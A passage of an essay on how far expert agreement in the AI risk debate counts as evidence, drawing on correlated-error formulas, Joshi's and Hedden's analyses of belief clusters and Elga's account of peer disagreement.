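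Yudkowsky's history suggests how reasoning could produce the split. Torres recounts that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky went from looking forward to the singularity to fearing that it might destroy humanity. Believing that AI is more dangerous is a reason to prefer slower development, but not a reason to expect AI to be less powerful. Yudkowsky now wants a pause but seems to have kept the expectation that AI will be powerful, as internal coherence predicts. However, most people who now share these views did not work them out in that order, and many learned them from Yudkowsky.

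The ideologies are connected partly by reasons and partly by people. Someone who expects trillions of people to live in space has a reason to think extinction would be a far greater loss, so belief in space settlement supports longtermism. Rationalism is connected to AI risk through people. Someone can learn to reason better without forming any opinion on superintelligence, but Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community and also wrote about AI risk, so people who came for one subject also encountered the other.

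Longtermism gives people a reason to care more about extinction, but not to think it more likely. Brennan makes a related point about climate change. The philosopher Toby Ord gives climate change a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, and longtermists who put AI first do so because they consider AI more dangerous. If longtermists think an AI catastrophe is more likely than other people do, the philosophy cannot be a direct reason for the difference. They may have studied the arguments more closely, chosen the philosophy because they were already worried about AI, or adopted both views from the same friends.

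People with opposing worldviews can also support the same policy. Torres was a longtermist for years and now considers the ideology dangerous, but still supports a moratorium on AI research, as Brennan points out. Torres and Yudkowsky agree about how fast AI research should proceed but disagree about much else. A survey that counted everyone who supports a moratorium as part of the safety camp would misclassify Torres.

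Scholars who reconstruct the history of ancient manuscripts look for shared mistakes. Two copies with the same odd mistake probably have a common ancestor, since copyists working from different sources are more likely to agree on the correct word than on the same error. In the history of ideas, a shared belief that no argument connects to people's other beliefs is similar evidence of a common source.

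The prejudices that Gebru and Torres describe could be evidence of this kind, since nothing about AI risk implies them. But quotations from prominent figures don't show that these prejudices are more common among people worried about AI than among others with similar jobs and education. The safety researchers' greater openness to AI moral patients in Field's survey is more promising evidence, because other experts answered the same question, but very few safety researchers took part.

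## How much a bundled camp counts as evidence

Someone new to the AI risk debate cannot check every argument, and may reasonably start by asking what informed people think. If most safety researchers doubt that an off switch would work, the weight of their opinion depends on how they reached it. If a hundred researchers studied the problem independently and reached the same conclusion, their agreement is strong evidence. If ninety-nine of them repeated what the hundredth had told them, their agreement is no better evidence than that one researcher's opinion.

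### The effective number of opinions

Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. For n people whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent opinions is

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If the errors of 100 experts correlate at r = 0.3, their average forecast is about as accurate as that of 3.3 independent experts. Suppose they are forecasting when AGI will arrive, and each one's error has a standard deviation of ten years. The error of their average forecast then has a standard deviation of 5.5 years, compared with one year if their errors were independent.

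| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding people soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the formula to panels of judges. Twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their random errors still partly cancel, falling to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel's verdicts become steadier but not much less biased.

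Unanimity is also weaker evidence when errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 AI advisers that are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they err independently, all 14 will be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. In simulations with a correlation of 0.2 between the variables that determined whether each adviser was right, this happened about once in 2,000 questions.

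### Shared evidence and shared error

The correlation r is between people's errors, not their opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, point out that competent jurors should tend to agree even if they never speak to one another, because the defendant's guilt or innocence affects what they all conclude. The relevant correlation is the one that remains when the truth is held fixed, as it would if sunny weather made every juror more lenient.

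Shared evidence can lead people to the same correct or mistaken conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Good evidence makes everyone's errors smaller, even if the remaining errors are highly correlated. If the 100 forecasters all relied on one excellent study, their errors might correlate perfectly but have a standard deviation of only two years. Their average would then be more accurate than the average with an error of 5.5 years, although they would count as one opinion instead of 3.3. This is because the formula measures how much more accurate a group's average is than a typical member, and doesn't measure how accurate that member is.

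Nobody can yet calculate r for beliefs about AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answers. Agreement within a camp is no substitute, because people sorted into camps by their opinions will agree by definition. The correlation probably varies by question. It should be higher for AGI timelines, on which many forum users defer to the same few forecasters, than for the behaviour of current models, which researchers can test for themselves.

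If errors were highly correlated within each camp, the relative size of the camps would hardly matter. Suppose 90 researchers entered the field through one social network and 10 through another, and errors correlate at 0.9 within each network but not between them. The 90 then count as 1.11 independent opinions and the 10 as 1.10, so the two networks should get almost equal weight. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) recommends averaging the opinions within each camp first, then taking a weighted average of the results, when experts are polarized and their camps are independent of each other.

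Comparing camps cannot reveal an error they share. In Arbuzov's model, averaging judgments leaves a bias common to every judge unchanged. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen learned from the same earlier writers that AI will largely determine the future, their agreement on this is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is.

### Two opposite bundles

The formula deals with one question at a time. A separate argument is based on the same people taking the same sides on many questions. Ten unrelated two-sided questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, so if most people hold one of just two combinations, something other than the truth is probably influencing their answers. Suppose each person has a 0.8 probability of answering each question correctly, independently of their other answers. About 11 per cent of people would get all ten right, but only one in ten million would get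 all ten wrong. Tracking the truth could therefore produce one large cluster, but not a second one with the opposite answers.

Huemer (2016), in *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, argued that neither the liberal nor the conservative cluster of beliefs is likely to be the true one. On his account, some people may be good at finding the truth in general, which would lead them to agree on unrelated issues, but people who are bad at it should have beliefs that are unrelated to the truth, not systematically opposed to it.

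Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, develops the argument using nine political claims on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes and the minimum wage. In a survey of 406 Americans, answers to seemingly unrelated claims had pairwise correlations of roughly 0.4, and a single dimension accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in all nine. Joshi compares this pattern with the results of a difficult physics test, on which physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would scatter. Partisans who believe their own side is right about everything must think the other side is "anti-reliable", meaning wrong more often than someone who guesses.

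Joshi accepts that this is possible but thinks it needs an explanation, which is hard to find when the subjects are unrelated. Partisans should therefore become less confident, especially if opinions cluster tightly across many unrelated issues. Joshi suggests that they study the other side's best evidence rather than switch sides on a few issues at random, which would be no more rational than reading tea leaves.

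### When the questions are linked

The argument does not apply to questions that depend on a single underlying belief. Joshi gives the example of an engineer who plans a moon landing with the wrong figure for lunar gravity and so gets many calculations wrong. Beliefs about an AI's goals, its self-preservation drives and the off switch are similarly connected. Someone who wrongly doubts that AIs will have goals will probably also be wrong about the drives and the switch, without having any general tendency to believe falsehoods.

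We should therefore expect two opposite clusters of views on these questions even if everyone reasons well. But the links between the questions also make agreement less informative. If a newcomer finds a safety researcher's views on goals, drives and the switch all plausible, that is closer to one piece of evidence in the researcher's favour than three.

If the linked beliefs count as one question, and the speed of development and moral patients as two more, there are only eight combinations, and a quarter of people would hold one of two opposite combinations by chance. Views on moral patients barely correlated with the others in Field's survey, so the bundle may consist of two questions, in which case half of people would hold one of two opposite combinations by chance. Joshi's argument would be stronger if larger surveys confirmed that safety researchers also share distinctive views on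 moral patients and on whether existing methods can produce AGI.

The speed of development is a harder case. Joshi argues that concern for the worst-off doesn't by itself unite the liberal positions on immigration, the minimum wage and affirmative action, because it supports them only when combined with disputed factual claims. Someone with the same concern could oppose a higher minimum wage because they think it destroys poor people's jobs.

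Similarly, fear of catastrophe supports slower development only when combined with other claims, such as that a careful company can slow down without letting a reckless one take the lead. OpenAI's early backers, who distrusted Google, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar fears. Many worried experts who want slower development may have adopted these other claims from their camp. If so, their agreement about speed should count as weaker evidence than their agreement about the danger.

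### When one side is more reliable

One camp might also be better at judging all the questions. Joshi looks for a trait that could make one political side consistently right and the other consistently wrong. Low intelligence would not do this, because it would scatter people's answers instead of reversing them, but differences in moral instincts might. If instincts about loyalty, authority and sanctity mislead people, conservatives could go wrong together on the issues those instincts affect, but if the instincts are a good guide to moral truth, liberals could go wrong instead.

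In the AI debate, the relevant trait might be openness to speculative ideas. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Ingroup deference* argues that one reason to defer to effective altruists is that they are by temperament more open to "sci-fi possibilities", which have increasingly come true. Differences in openness could explain both clusters, since people who habitually dismiss strange forecasts will be wrong whenever strange things happen. But a good record on how fast AI improves is only limited evidence of good judgement about whether people could switch it off. Such a record would not clearly favour one camp either, since the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate barely differed on technical progress.

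In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden rejects the claim that a mistaken camp must be anti-reliable. Liberals and conservatives agree on a vast number of things, including that slavery should be illegal, but people don't think of these as political issues because nobody disputes them. A camp could be right about most things and still be wrong about the few on which it disagrees with its opponents.

Hedden also offers a model in which belonging to a cluster is a good sign. Suppose everyone has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions. Some people think independently, while the rest copy all their answers from a randomly chosen leader. Among the independent thinkers, the most common set of answers is the completely correct one. So if there are two clusters, one should consist of independent thinkers who are right about everything, and the other of a leader's followers.

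In this model, someone who learns they belong to one of the two clusters should raise their probability of being right about everything from 0.6 per cent to about 50 per cent. But on each question where the clusters disagree, their confidence should fall from 60 per cent to about 50 per cent, unless they have other evidence about which cluster is right. So even on Hedden's account, belonging to a camp is no reason to be confident about the questions that divide the camps.

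The model also explains small clusters better than large camps. Only 0.6 per cent of independent thinkers would get all ten answers right. If 40 per cent of a population gave the same ten answers, nearly all of them would have to be followers. Hedden accepts that the correct cluster need not be large or prominent. For unrelated questions, a large camp with uniform views is more likely to have grown by copying than by independent discovery.

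### Well-founded beliefs that add no evidence

Copying a belief can be reasonable. Followers in Hedden's model are right as often as independent thinkers, and would be right more often if the leaders were unusually good judges. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people may trust their own side because they infer it is more likely to be right, rather than out of loyalty. By the same reasoning, a student who takes an expert's word about the off switch may have a well-founded belief without being able to defend it.

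An outsider should still count the student's and the expert's opinions as one. As Dietrich and Spiekermann note, a majority that blindly follows a leader is no wiser than the leader. Followers who examined the leader's reasons before agreeing do add some evidence, because they might have found a mistake.

### Whether to count an opponent as a peer

A person who already has a view also has to decide how much weight to give those who disagree. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in a 2007 paper, which Joshi discusses, that people should give a peer's judgement the same weight as their own. Elga counts someone as your peer on a question if you think, without relying on your own reasoning about the question, that the two of you would be equally likely to be right if you disagreed about it. Two friends who get different answers to a multiplication problem can usually judge this, because each knows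 the other's record at arithmetic.

Elga thought political disagreements were different. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these allied issues. This gives Ann grounds to expect that Beth is the mistaken one, even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, so Elga's rule does not require her to treat Beth as a peer.

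One worry is that Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way, so each could remain confident while listening mainly to people who already agree with her. Elga replied that people should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that the rule requires them to change their views considerably when they disagree with someone about only a few connected issues. If they disagree about nearly everything relevant, he thought there might be no neutral standpoint from which to judge the other person. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025), philosophers have responded mostly negatively to views of this type. Joshi's challenge also remains, because it concerns the pattern of beliefs across a population and does not assume that opponents are peers.

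The surer someone is of their own view, the more a disagreement should lower their opinion of an opponent's judgement. Suppose a safety researcher thinks a sceptic is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 80 per cent of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. If the researcher is certain of their own answer to a two-sided question, one disagreement should lower the probability that the sceptic is a good judge from 50 to 29 per cent. If the researcher is only 60 per cent sure, it should fall only to 47 per cent. Two camps can therefore dismiss each other this thoroughly only if both start out very confident in their own answers.

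The probability also depends on how the questions are linked. For a researcher who is certain of every answer, disagreements on four unrelated questions would lower it to 2.5 per cent, but it should stay at about 29 per cent if all four follow from a single disagreement about whether AIs will have goals. A researcher who treated the sceptic's views on goals, drives, the off switch and catastrophe as separate mistakes would be counting the same mistake four times.

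People who disagree about a premise can still be peers in judging what follows from it. A safety researcher who rejects LeCun's view of AI drives could still ask him how well shutdown would work if AIs did have such drives, and take the answer seriously.

Disagreement about an unlinked belief is a much weaker reason to dismiss someone. A researcher's opinion on moral patients is a poor guide to how well they understand shutdown, much as a doctor's opinion of an insomnia drug was a poor guide to the doctor's migraine results in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. People on opposite sides of the risk debate will often agree about AI welfare, and they can also compare their judgement on what current models can do. If a sceptic and a safety researcher find each other equally careful on such questions, they have some independent reason to treat each other as peers, and Elga's rule would then require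 both to become less confident in their views about shutdown.
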